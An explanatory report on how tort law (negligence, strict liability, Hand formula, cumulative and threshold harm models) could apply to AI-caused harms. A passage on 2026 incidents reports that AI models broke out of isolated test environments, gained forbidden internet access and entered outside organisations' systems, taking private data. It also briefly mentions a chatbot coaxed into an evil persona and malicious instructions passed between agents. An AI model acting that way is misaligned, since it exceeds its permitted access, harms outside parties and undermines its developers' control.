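# Liability for AI-caused harms that may jump past thresholds

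## What does liability law do, and what changes when harm can jump?

Liability law determines who must pay, and how much, when an artificial intelligence system injures someone, damages property or causes some other loss. The rules come mostly from tort law, the part of civil law that lets a person who is wrongfully injured sue whoever caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case.

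Since about 1970, economists and legal scholars have studied how liability rules change the behaviour of people who might cause accidents. Their standard theory assumes that harm grows in proportion to the activity that causes it, so twice as many car journeys bring twice as many collisions. But some harm jumps when a threshold is passed. An electricity grid can lose several lines without a blackout, then lose one more and black out a region. If AI systems can cause harm of this kind, rules that work tolerably for car crashes may give developers too little reason to be careful, or leave victims without compensation.

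Members of the US Congress are already proposing new liability rules. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the obstacles to a lawsuit against an AI developer by outsiders its system has harmed (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

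Tort law has two main aims, compensation and deterrence. To compensate a victim, a court orders the injurer to pay compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. Someone who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage owes $3,000. Liability also deters, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The Congressional Research Service lists punishment as a third aim, and courts can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. A single payment can both compensate and deter, but a rule can also serve one of these aims very well and the other badly.

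### What a victim has to prove

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than the required care. The plaintiff must usually prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury of a kind courts recognise.

When AI causes physical damage, establishing a duty of care is seldom the obstacle to liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. Some senators want a firmer obligation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan that would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

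Courts routinely hear claims for bodily injury and property damage, but they have been less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, such as revenue a business loses without any damage to its property.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury. The second requirement may be awkward for AI companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain* that the firms that warn most candidly about their products also create the most evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Defence lawyers will reply that the same firms took pains to reduce it. The first requirement, but-for causation, is harder for the plaintiff to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)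 notes that people often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility.

The defendant must also be a legal person, and an AI system is not one. Jurors do not always find this natural. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to judge invented cases, and 36% put some of the fault on the AI system itself. In a real trial, jurors would have to assign that fault to a company or a human being.

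Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, whom many legal systems hold responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. American courts apply the rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably join that list but warn that courts rarely add to it.

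Product liability, an apparent second route, is officially "strict" but requires proof of fault for some kinds of defect. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), courts have drifted back towards negligence for design and warning defects, where the plaintiff has to show that the maker had a reasonable alternative or should have given a better warning. Only manufacturing defects still carry liability without proof of fault. The same work nevertheless describes a truly strict rule as a viable path for AI.

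### How much care a court requires

The best-known test of breach comes from the American appeals judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller pierced the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

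Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. A defendant who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Keeping a man aboard during working hours was a small burden, and a crowded wartime harbour in winter made P large, so the barge company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

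Courts rarely put numbers into the formula. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* accepts that in most cases nobody can quantify B, P and L, and it also criticises the formula on economic grounds. *Misalignments in Tort Law* observes that even courts that never mention the formula often compare the burden of a precaution with the risk it would remove. This is the more exact test, because it weighs the burden of one more precaution against the expected loss that precaution would prevent, not against the total expected loss.

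In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives an example in which an accident would cost the victim 100 and only the injurer can make it less likely. The last two columns show the injurer's expected total cost of care and damages under each rule. The standard for negligence is moderate care.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost, strict liability | Injurer's cost, negligence |
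|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected loss by 5, while going from moderate to high costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2. On this view, some accidents are worth tolerating because preventing them would cost more than the accidents themselves. Both rules lead the injurer to choose moderate care, since it has the lowest number in each column, 13 in one and 3 in the other.

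### Why the two rules produce the same care

The general version is hardly longer. In Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, the injurer spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does a fixed harm h. Society wants to minimise

x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Call the level of care that does this x∗. Assume that the injurer can pay whatever it owes, and that it is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 exactly as it would treat a certain bill for $10,000.

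Under strict liability the injurer pays x for care and, with probability p(x), pays h in damages. Its expected cost is x + p(x)h, the same sum society wants to minimise, so the injurer chooses the socially optimal level of care, x∗.

Suppose that courts applying negligence set the required care at x∗, the level that minimizes x + p(x)h. Spending more than x∗ would be a waste, because x∗ already frees the injurer from liability. If the injurer spends less, it is liable for any accident and its expected cost is x + p(x)h. That is at least x∗ + p(x∗)h, which is at least x∗. So the injurer does best by spending x∗.

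The rules still differ in other ways. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the loss after the event. Under negligence, it must also determine how careful the injurer was and how careful it should have been, which requires some knowledge of p(x) and h. Negligence also gives the injurer less reason to limit its activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity it carries on.

The largest difference is in compensation. If courts set the standard correctly and injurers meet it, nobody is liable under negligence, and victims bear all remaining losses. In the table, that is an expected 10 out of an original 15. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the concern that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk AI agents pose to third parties, negligence may be an inadequate framework for the harm they still cause.

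In the negligence column, the injurer's cost drops from 15 to 3 when it reaches the required care, although the expected loss falls only from 15 to 10. The negligence rule itself creates most of that drop, which is easy to confuse with a threshold in the harm. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "liability cliff" for points in American law where a small change in someone's share of fault makes the sum owed jump. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, for instance, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury recovers nothing, while the more common comparative rule would give her $99,000. Liability cliffs and jumps in harm can each occur without the other.

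Shavell remarks that the result still holds when h is not fixed and care changes the whole probability distribution of harm, rather than only the chance of one known loss. Society then minimises x plus the expected harm at that level of care. A strictly liable injurer faces the same sum, and the argument for negligence is unchanged. So a jump in harm does not by itself undermine the theory. Any problem must come from people misjudging the expected harm or from the assumptions about who pays and how.

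### Four shapes of harm

A harm function describes how total damage depends on how much of an activity there is or how badly it fails. Four kinds matter here.

Harm is proportional when each additional unit of a product adds the same damage, so that n units cause harm H(n) = an for some constant a. Daughety and Reinganum (2011), in *Cumulative Harm and Resilient Liability Rules for Product Markets*, write that the traditional economic model of torts assumes proportional harm. This assumption is convenient because it lets a court decide how safe a product should be without considering how many units people use.

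Cumulative harm rises faster than the activity that causes it. If H(n) = an², for example, doubling the use n quadruples the harm. *Cumulative Harm, Products Liability, and Bilateral Care* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2013) gives as examples painkillers whose side effects worsen with the dose, bacteria in food, mercury or lead that builds up in the body, and online tracking, where the loss of privacy can grow as data accumulate. When harm is cumulative, the right level of care for each unit depends on how many units there are.

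Threshold harm stays low until it passes some level and then jumps. In the simplest version, H(n) = an up to a threshold T, and H(n) = an + J beyond it, where J is the size of the jump. American courts have encountered something similar in pollution cases. *Restoring Natural Resources with Destination Driven Costs* argues that the cost of cleaning up a polluted site is rarely a continuous function of the injury, because it depends mainly on which technology the engineers choose, and the contaminant's concentration has little influence on that choice.

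Harm is fat-tailed when rare losses are so large that they dominate the average. This term describes odds, while the other three describe a curve. Suppose that losses ten times as large are only five times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size then adds twice as much to the average as the step below it, so the average depends mostly on the largest possible losses. Years of ordinary claims would be little help in estimating it.

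Several of these can occur together. A computer worm might cost each victim $1,000, so the harm is proportional to the number of victims, but that number is usually a few hundred and very rarely ten million, which gives the total a fat tail. Thresholds and cumulative harm can also combine. In the climate model in *Uncertain environmental and economic damages*, damage begins to curve upwards only past an unknown temperature, somewhere between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming in one set of calculations. A seldom-crossed threshold can itself produce a fat tail. The only two that cannot coexist are proportional and cumulative harm over the same stretch of the curve, though either can describe the stretch before a jump.

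### A fault that stops a payment system

Suppose a software fault costs each firm it hits $1 million. If it hits more than 1,000 firms, a payment system they all depend on also stops, which adds $50 billion. These numbers are invented, but Kahn relays an Axios report, which cited no specific sources, that officials at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a large-scale incident that could shut off financial services.

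| Firms hit | Direct loss | Loss from the stopped payment system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0.5 billion | none | $0.5 billion |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | none | $1 billion |
| 1,500 | $1.5 billion | $50 billion | $51.5 billion |

If the fault is equally likely to hit 500 or 1,500 firms, the loss is either $0.5 billion or $51.5 billion, and the larger figure includes the $50 billion jump. The average loss is therefore $26 billion, of which $1 billion is direct losses and $25 billion comes from the one-in-two chance of the jump. An estimate based only on a fault of average size, 1,000 firms, would be $1 billion and would leave out the jump.

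Suppose the fault had a 10% chance of occurring and $500 million of extra testing would have prevented it. A court that applies the Hand formula and uses the typical loss for L gets P times L of $100 million, and finds that the developer was right to skip the testing. With the true average loss, P times L is $2.6 billion, and the developer was plainly negligent.

The mistake also affects which precautions look worthwhile. Suppose one precaution halves the damage to each firm, and another releases the software in stages so that a fault never reaches more than 900 firms. For a fault that hits 1,000 firms, halving the damage saves $500 million and the staged release saves only $100 million. Averaged over the two sizes that can occur, halving the damage still saves $500 million, but the staged release saves $25.3 billion because it keeps the payment system running.

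Estimating the loss from the average size of a fault always gives too low a figure when harm is cumulative, but the figure can be too low or too high when harm has a threshold. If the possible sizes were 700 and 1,500 firms, the average would be 1,100, just past the threshold, and a fault of that size would cost $51.1 billion. The true average loss would be $26.1 billion, about half as much. A court therefore has to ask how likely the fault is to cross the threshold, because adding a safety margin to the typical loss would not correct the error.

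Under negligence, the court sets the standard of care using its own estimate of the expected harm. If the court has overlooked the jump, the standard will be too low, and a developer that knows better can still save money by meeting it. Under strict liability, the court can wait and count the damage, so the developer's forecast is the one that matters. This is an advantage if developers know more than judges, as they often will. The advantage is smaller if the developer has seen twenty earlier faults that each hit fewer than 1,000 firms, because that record would not show that a jump exists.

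Even a perfect forecast helps only if the developer would have to pay for the harm it foresees. Much of the $50 billion would be business lost by people whose own property was undamaged. Courts hesitate to award damages for this kind of harm, called pure economic loss, in negligence cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to limit "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability. If the developer had to pay only the firms it hit directly, its expected bill would be $1 billion for a fault that causes $26 billion of harm on average, and a fully rational developer would behave the same way as one that had not noticed the threshold.

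Even if courts do award the whole loss, the proof that both rules produce the right care rests on four assumptions that are harder to defend when harm can jump past a threshold.

- **Ability to pay:** a developer worth $5 billion loses the same $5 billion whether it owes $6 billion or $51.5 billion, which makes it judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages it is liable for.
- **Indifference to risk:** few firms, and fewer victims, would treat an even chance of losing $51.5 billion or $0.5 billion as the same thing as a certain loss of $26 billion.
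- **Known magnitude:** neither a court nor a developer can work out the right level of care without some idea of where the threshold lies and how large the jump would be.
- **A single cause:** the model has one injurer, but three developers whose separate faults each hit 400 firms could stop the payment system together when no one of them could have done it alone.

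## Is harm from AI likely to jump past thresholds?

Harm from AI could jump past thresholds, but the public record contains no clear case yet. A jump is more plausible because businesses already rely on a handful of AI models, and the models' ability to break into computer systems rose sharply in 2026. Losses so far are much smaller than the hypothetical $50 billion payment failure, and the largest scenarios are still conjecture.

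People who argue about this sometimes have different jumps in mind. In a capability jump, an AI system can suddenly do something that no earlier system could. Threshold harm requires a jump in damage, and either jump can happen without the other. A new model might find ten times as many software flaws as the last one but cause no damage because defenders used it first. A model that hasn't changed for a year might bring down a payment system because one more bank has started to rely on it. Liability law deals with damage, so evidence about capability is only indirectly relevant.

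Some serious harm would build up gradually. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, contrasts cyberattacks, which could cause damage suddenly, with cultural and environmental effects, which may accumulate over a long time. Tran adds that experts still dispute how likely the catastrophic versions of these harms are and when they might come.

### One flaw in a widely used model

A flaw in one provider's foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products, could reach thousands of businesses at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for about 80% of the foundation model market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents. The plan's lead author works for an AI underwriting company, which has a commercial interest in persuading insurers to cover agents.

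Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Researchers have also found a weakness that affected every customer of one company's AI agent product and could have exposed their data. But Trout and colleagues note that security researchers discovered most of the documented weaknesses of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale.

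Ordinary software has caused much greater harm. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers in many countries, and Trout and colleagues estimate the US losses at tens of billions of dollars.

These harms are correlated, meaning that a shared cause hits many victims at once. The total harm can still be proportional to the number of firms hit, so correlation alone does not make these threshold harms. The harm jumps only if losing so many firms at once causes something else to fail. We cannot tell from a single total for the CrowdStrike outage how much of the loss came from such a jump.

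Insurers have begun to write scenarios for AI failures. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes four from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Only the outage would necessarily hit many firms at once, and none of the four includes a loss figure.

In Trout and colleagues' worst case, an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage reduces US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. The extra loss comes from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses delaying AI projects, regulators reacting and investors pulling out. They point to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the market for terrorism insurance collapsed and construction projects stopped until the government stepped in. This would be a threshold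 harm, since most of the loss would come from a collapse of confidence that smaller accidents do not cause. But Trout and colleagues do not give the scenario a probability, and they urge risk modellers to begin building formal AI catastrophe scenarios. Most of the loss would also be pure economic loss, which courts seldom make a defendant pay.

### Failures that spread

When systems depend on one another, their average fragility is a poor guide to how far a failure will spread. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026), a mathematical study of how harmful behaviour spreads inside institutions, illustrates this with ten people. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be doing something before that person joins in.

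Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all ten join. Now suppose five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so the average is still 4.5. Five people start at once and nobody follows them.

A small change can also decide the outcome. If the person with threshold 3 in the fully spread-out group had a threshold of 4 instead, the behaviour would stop at three people, because everyone left would be waiting for at least four. The arithmetic would be the same for ten companies' AI agents if each failed once enough of the others had. Someone who knew only that three had failed could not tell whether the group was safe or one small change away from all ten failing.

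The observed cases involving AI are mild. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then drew on those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that pass from one AI agent to another. Trout and colleagues report that no such failure has lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. They expect that at most fifty people in the world study failures among interacting agents full time, so the lack of severe cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

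### New capabilities and new misuse

Some kinds of misuse are impossible until a model reaches a certain level of ability. Hacking is the best-documented example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic initially restricted access so that defenders could fix their systems.

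A UK hacking test has produced good evidence of a jump in AI capability. On 1 December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), just after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the test contained no planted flaw for them to find.

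Damage has not followed the same pattern so far. In early November the NCSC's chief executive said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

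Three weeks later the agency did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the agency saw. A larger number of familiar attacks looks more like harm rising with the activity than like harm crossing a threshold.

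NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. A jump in damage would be easiest to imagine in infrastructure such as the power grid, but these attacks are still a forecast.

Harm from biological weapons is even more speculative. Trout and colleagues report that experts fear future models could help terrorists make them. They put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at roughly $20 trillion, compared with $150 billion for the September 11 attacks, so an attack that started a pandemic could cause enormous losses.

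### Defences that run out of capacity

Many defences work well up to a limit and badly beyond it. Suppose a company can fix 100 software flaws a week. It keeps up if researchers report 90 a week, but if they report 110, its backlog grows by ten every week and attackers always have unfixed flaws to use. AI tools are increasing the number of flaws that people find, but nobody has shown that defenders in general have passed such a limit. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature, as Martin notes.

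Backup providers can have a limit too. Most companies that build on AI models keep a second provider ready in case the first one fails, which Trout and colleagues count as a reason to worry less about a single provider. Suppose three providers each handle 100 million requests an hour and can each handle at most 140 million. If one loses 80 million requests an hour of capacity, it can still handle 60 million, the other two take an extra 20 million each, and customers notice nothing. If it fails completely, the other two would have to handle 150 million each. That would leave 20 million requests an hour unanswered if they turn away the excess, or all 300 million if they crash under the load.

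Whether harm jumps in this example depends on how the surviving providers had set up their systems to handle overload. Trout and colleagues observe that firms have mostly designed today's protections, such as limits on how many requests a customer can send, to manage their own load. Few firms have a reason to pay for protections that contain a failure across the whole network.

Unrelated failures that happen close together can be mistaken for a correlated AI failure. Within about a week in November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration all had technical failures, and a communications breakdown grounded aircraft for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the failures seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions.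 The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that they were linked or that criminals had caused them. AI may still matter indirectly, because companies are hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered, and a hurried patch can itself cause a fault.

### Reasons to expect gradual harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital has to buy an AI system, train its staff and rewrite its procedures before the system's mistakes can hurt many patients. If most organisations take this long to adopt AI, exposure to its failures will grow slowly, and people will have time to correct early mistakes.

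Incident data give this view some support. Trout and colleagues built indexes of reported AI incidents and AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly quadrupled while use rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of events. A count of incidents also gives a $500 refund the same weight as a $50 million loss, so it is of limited use for studying rare disasters.

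The same authors see signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with twenty times as much use, the largest loss of the year would tend to be larger even if each use had become no more dangerous.

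The argument from slow adoption is also incomplete, because harm could jump when exposure reaches a certain level, however slowly exposure grows. If banks move their payments to one AI provider at 1% a month, the month in which they pass a dangerous level of dependence may look just like the month before. Slow adoption also does little to hold back attackers. A criminal can start using a new model on the day of its release, and can use it against an organisation that has adopted no AI.

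What slow adoption does offer is time to learn from small failures, provided that small failures happen.

### Do small failures come first?

Several liability proposals depend on whether smaller harms come before a catastrophe. For example, a court would award near-miss damages, a form of punitive damages, after a harm the developer can afford to pay for. The court would base the amount on the catastrophe that the same conduct risked. If the catastrophe comes first, there is no earlier lawsuit in which to award these damages.

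The AI intrusions of 2026 are the most direct evidence available. In July, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access. But the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the broader problem.

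The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six (about one in 23,500) in which its models had entered real systems, belonging to three outside organisations in total. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and neither had noticed anything.

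So small failures did occur, and the developers could probably have easily paid any damages for them. But victims don't sue over harm they haven't noticed. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, and they note that some insurers have helped policyholders hide damaging information.

The amount of warning also depends on the mechanism. A provider whose models reach thousands of firms will probably have minor faults before a major one. When failures spread between systems, small ones may well come first, but as the ten-person example shows, their size can be a poor guide to the size of the next. With a new capability, the first serious misuse could be the catastrophe. A hacking test can give warning, but a model that solves a test injures nobody, so there is no plaintiff. A growing backlog of unfixed flaws is also a warning, and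 it may appear long before anyone has an injury to sue over.

Other industries have learned a good deal by collecting records of their failures. Trout and colleagues describe how American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. But anaesthetic accidents harm one patient at a time, so they have no threshold to cross. Nuclear power is a closer comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators pooled incident data and inspected one another's plants, and serious accidents declined sharply. Studying minor faults may have helped operators prevent major ones, although the inspections and stricter accreditation could explain much of the improvement.

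A catastrophe may follow a smaller harm without any lawsuit in between. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of catastrophes are preceded by a harm the developer could afford to pay for, that victims notice half of those harms, and that they can trace half of the ones they notice to a developer. A court would then have a chance to act before only 20% of catastrophes. The law could help by making harms easier to notice and trace, through compulsory incident reports and better records of what AI agents do. These measures would not lead to an earlier lawsuit when no smaller harm precedes the catastrophe.

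## Is strict liability or negligence better when harm grows faster than use?

Strict liability is usually better when harm grows faster than use, because it gives even a careful firm a reason to limit its activity, while negligence does not. Negligence can still do better if a firm has little competition and most of the harm falls on outsiders, if victims could easily have protected themselves, or if AI brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it.

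The basic argument comes from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose drivers take due care and still occasionally hit a pedestrian. Under negligence they owe nothing for these accidents, so they consider only their own enjoyment and convenience when deciding how far to drive, and may go out "on a mere whim". Under strict liability each mile adds to the damages they expect to pay for injuring pedestrians, so they drive only if the trip is worth more to them than those damages.

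The liability rule affects the prices businesses charge. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers in a competitive market charge fares that cover the cost of the ride but not the injuries to pedestrians. These fares are too low, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and demand falls.

This argument concerns harm to strangers. Customers who understand a risk already allow for it when they decide what to buy, so negligence can lead to the right amount of use. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who underestimate the risk eat out too often under negligence, but under strict liability the price of a meal includes the risk even if diners underestimate it. A company that buys an AI agent may or may not understand how often it fails, but people whose records the agent leaks are strangers who had no part in the purchase.

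### Activity level in numbers

Suppose a firm already takes the care the law requires and has to decide how many times, q, to use an AI system. The marginal benefit is 100 − q, all of which goes to the firm, so the first use is worth about 100 and the hundredth almost nothing. Despite the firm's care, its use of the system causes total harm of 0.5q² to third parties, so the marginal harm is q.

Another use is worthwhile for society as long as 100 − q is greater than q, so the best number of uses is 50. A strictly liable firm makes the same comparison and chooses 50. Under negligence, the firm pays for none of the harm and continues until it reaches 100 uses.

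| Rule | Uses | Benefit to the firm before paying | Harm to third parties | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for total harm | 50 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Flat charge equal to average harm | 67 | 4,444 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Negligence, careful firm | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The careful firm uses the system twice as much as it should and causes four times the harm. Its hundredth use is worth 0.5 to the firm and adds 99.5 in harm. By then, the activity's net value to society is zero, even though the firm has complied with the law.

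Negligence would also lead to 100 uses if harm were proportional to use, but the net loss to society would be smaller. If each use caused harm of 50, the best number of uses would still be 50, and total harm at 100 uses would still be 5,000. The extra 50 uses would cause a net loss of 1,250. That loss is 2,500 in the cumulative case because the later uses cause more of the harm.

The flat charge in the table arises if a regulator, or a court dividing one large bill among many small users, makes everyone pay the average harm per use. Each user treats the charge as fixed, and use settles where 100 − q equals 0.5q, at about 67. The charge is then 33 per use, but the last use adds 67 of harm. So users can pay the full cost of the damage they cause while use is still a third higher than it should be.

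### When the harm is a step

Suppose a threshold replaces the curve, so that each use causes harm of 10 and going past 70 uses causes a further 1,800 all at once. The best number of uses is 70, because continuing to 90 would add 200 of value, after counting the ordinary harm, but would cause the loss of 1,800.

How well strict liability works now depends on what the firm knows. In every row below, the step is in fact at 70.

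| Rule and what the firm knows | Uses | Harm | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, knows where the step is | 70 | 700 | 3,850 |
| Strict liability, knows the step is between 40 and 100 | 60 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Strict liability, does not know there is a step | 90 | 2,700 | 2,250 |
| Negligence, careful firm | 100 | 2,800 | 2,200 |

A strictly liable firm that knows where the threshold is stops just before it. If the firm thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, each use in that range adds a one-in-sixty chance of losing 1,800, or 30 in expected damages. The ordinary harm of 10 brings the expected damages from another use to 40, so the firm stops at 60. Because the firm is uncertain, its expected damages rise gradually with use instead of jumping at one point, and the usual argument for strict liability applies.

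Under strict liability, a firm that doesn't know about the step sets its use at 90, and the outcome is only 50 better than under negligence. Strict liability still compensates victims for 2,700 of harm if the firm can pay. A flat charge based on past experience would be 10 per use and would also lead the firm to set its use at 90.

Negligence would work well here if the court knew about the step, because it could rule that going past 70 uses is careless. Judges seldom ask whether a firm is doing too much of something, but a known limit is much easier to apply than a judgement about the value of each use. An engineer can set a weight limit for a bridge without knowing why anyone wants to cross it. Nobody yet knows where to set such a limit for AI, and developers are more likely than judges to find out.

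### Care and output together

These examples held care fixed. In the 2014 version of their article on cumulative harm, Daughety and Reinganum let a firm choose both its care, x, and its output, q. The firm is a monopolist, and its customers are the victims.

If harm is proportional to output, a firm that takes care x spends c(x) per unit on care and causes expected harm of h(x) per unit. The best level of care minimises c(x) + h(x), so it does not depend on how many units the firm sells. If total expected harm is instead h(x)q², where q is the number of units sold, harm per unit is h(x)q and the best level of care minimises c(x) + h(x)q. A safeguard that costs 1 per unit and lowers h(x) by 0.02 is then worth having only if the firm sells more than 50 units.

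When harm grows faster than use, negligence is harder to apply because a court cannot set the right standard of care without knowing the firm's output. A standard that was right last year will be too low once sales have doubled. A strictly liable firm adjusts its care as it grows, since it pays for the additional harm.

The monopolist would choose differently if it were not liable at all. With total harm of h(x)q², the average harm per unit is h(x)q and the marginal harm is 2h(x)q. Customers who bear the harm deduct the marginal harm from what they will pay for another unit. The firm charges the same price for every unit, so its revenue falls by twice the total harm.

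Daughety and Reinganum (2012) show in *Technical Appendix for "Cumulative Harm and Resilient Liability Rules for Product Markets"* that without liability, the firm makes half as many units as would be best for society and takes as much care as if it made the full number. Under strict liability, it makes more units and takes less care with each, and society is better off.

The firm also prefers strict liability, since it would rather pay for the actual harm than lose twice that amount in revenue. Under negligence, it therefore breaches the standard on purpose to become liable, which turns the negligence rule into strict liability. This strange prediction holds only if customers understand the harm well enough to price it and the firm loses nothing by being known as negligent.

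Daughety and Reinganum call a liability rule "resilient" if it has two properties:

- **Robust:** the rule still works when customers can't see how careful the firm is, and firms have no reason to undermine it.
- **Convergent:** if another body, such as a competition authority, moves output towards the best level, the firm's care moves towards the best level too.

Strict liability has both properties. The firm takes the right amount of care for any given output, so courts can focus on safety and leave monopoly to other institutions. Without liability, the firm's care becomes increasingly excessive as output rises. Negligence lacks the first property because the firm has an incentive to breach the standard of care.

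Customers can often reduce harm too, but full compensation would give them little reason to do so. The 2013 paper by Daughety and Reinganum therefore adds a defence of contributory negligence, so that careless customers recover nothing. Both sides then take the right amount of care for any given output. For example, a developer with this defence would not have to compensate a customer who gave an AI agent the passwords to the company's bank accounts.

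### When most of the victims are outsiders

The ranking can change if a product also harms people who did not buy it. Friehe, Langlais and Schulte (2021) also model a monopolist, but divide the harm between its customers and third parties, in *Firm Liability When Third Parties and Consumers Incur Cumulative Harm*. They find that negligence, or even no liability, can be better for society than strict liability.

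A monopolist already sells too little in order to keep its price high. Strict liability makes every unit more expensive, so output falls further. Outsiders' losses don't affect what customers will pay, so when outsiders bear most of the harm, the firm gains by escaping liability. A court can therefore offer the firm an exemption in return for more care. The firm accepts, and sells more because it no longer pays for the remaining harm.

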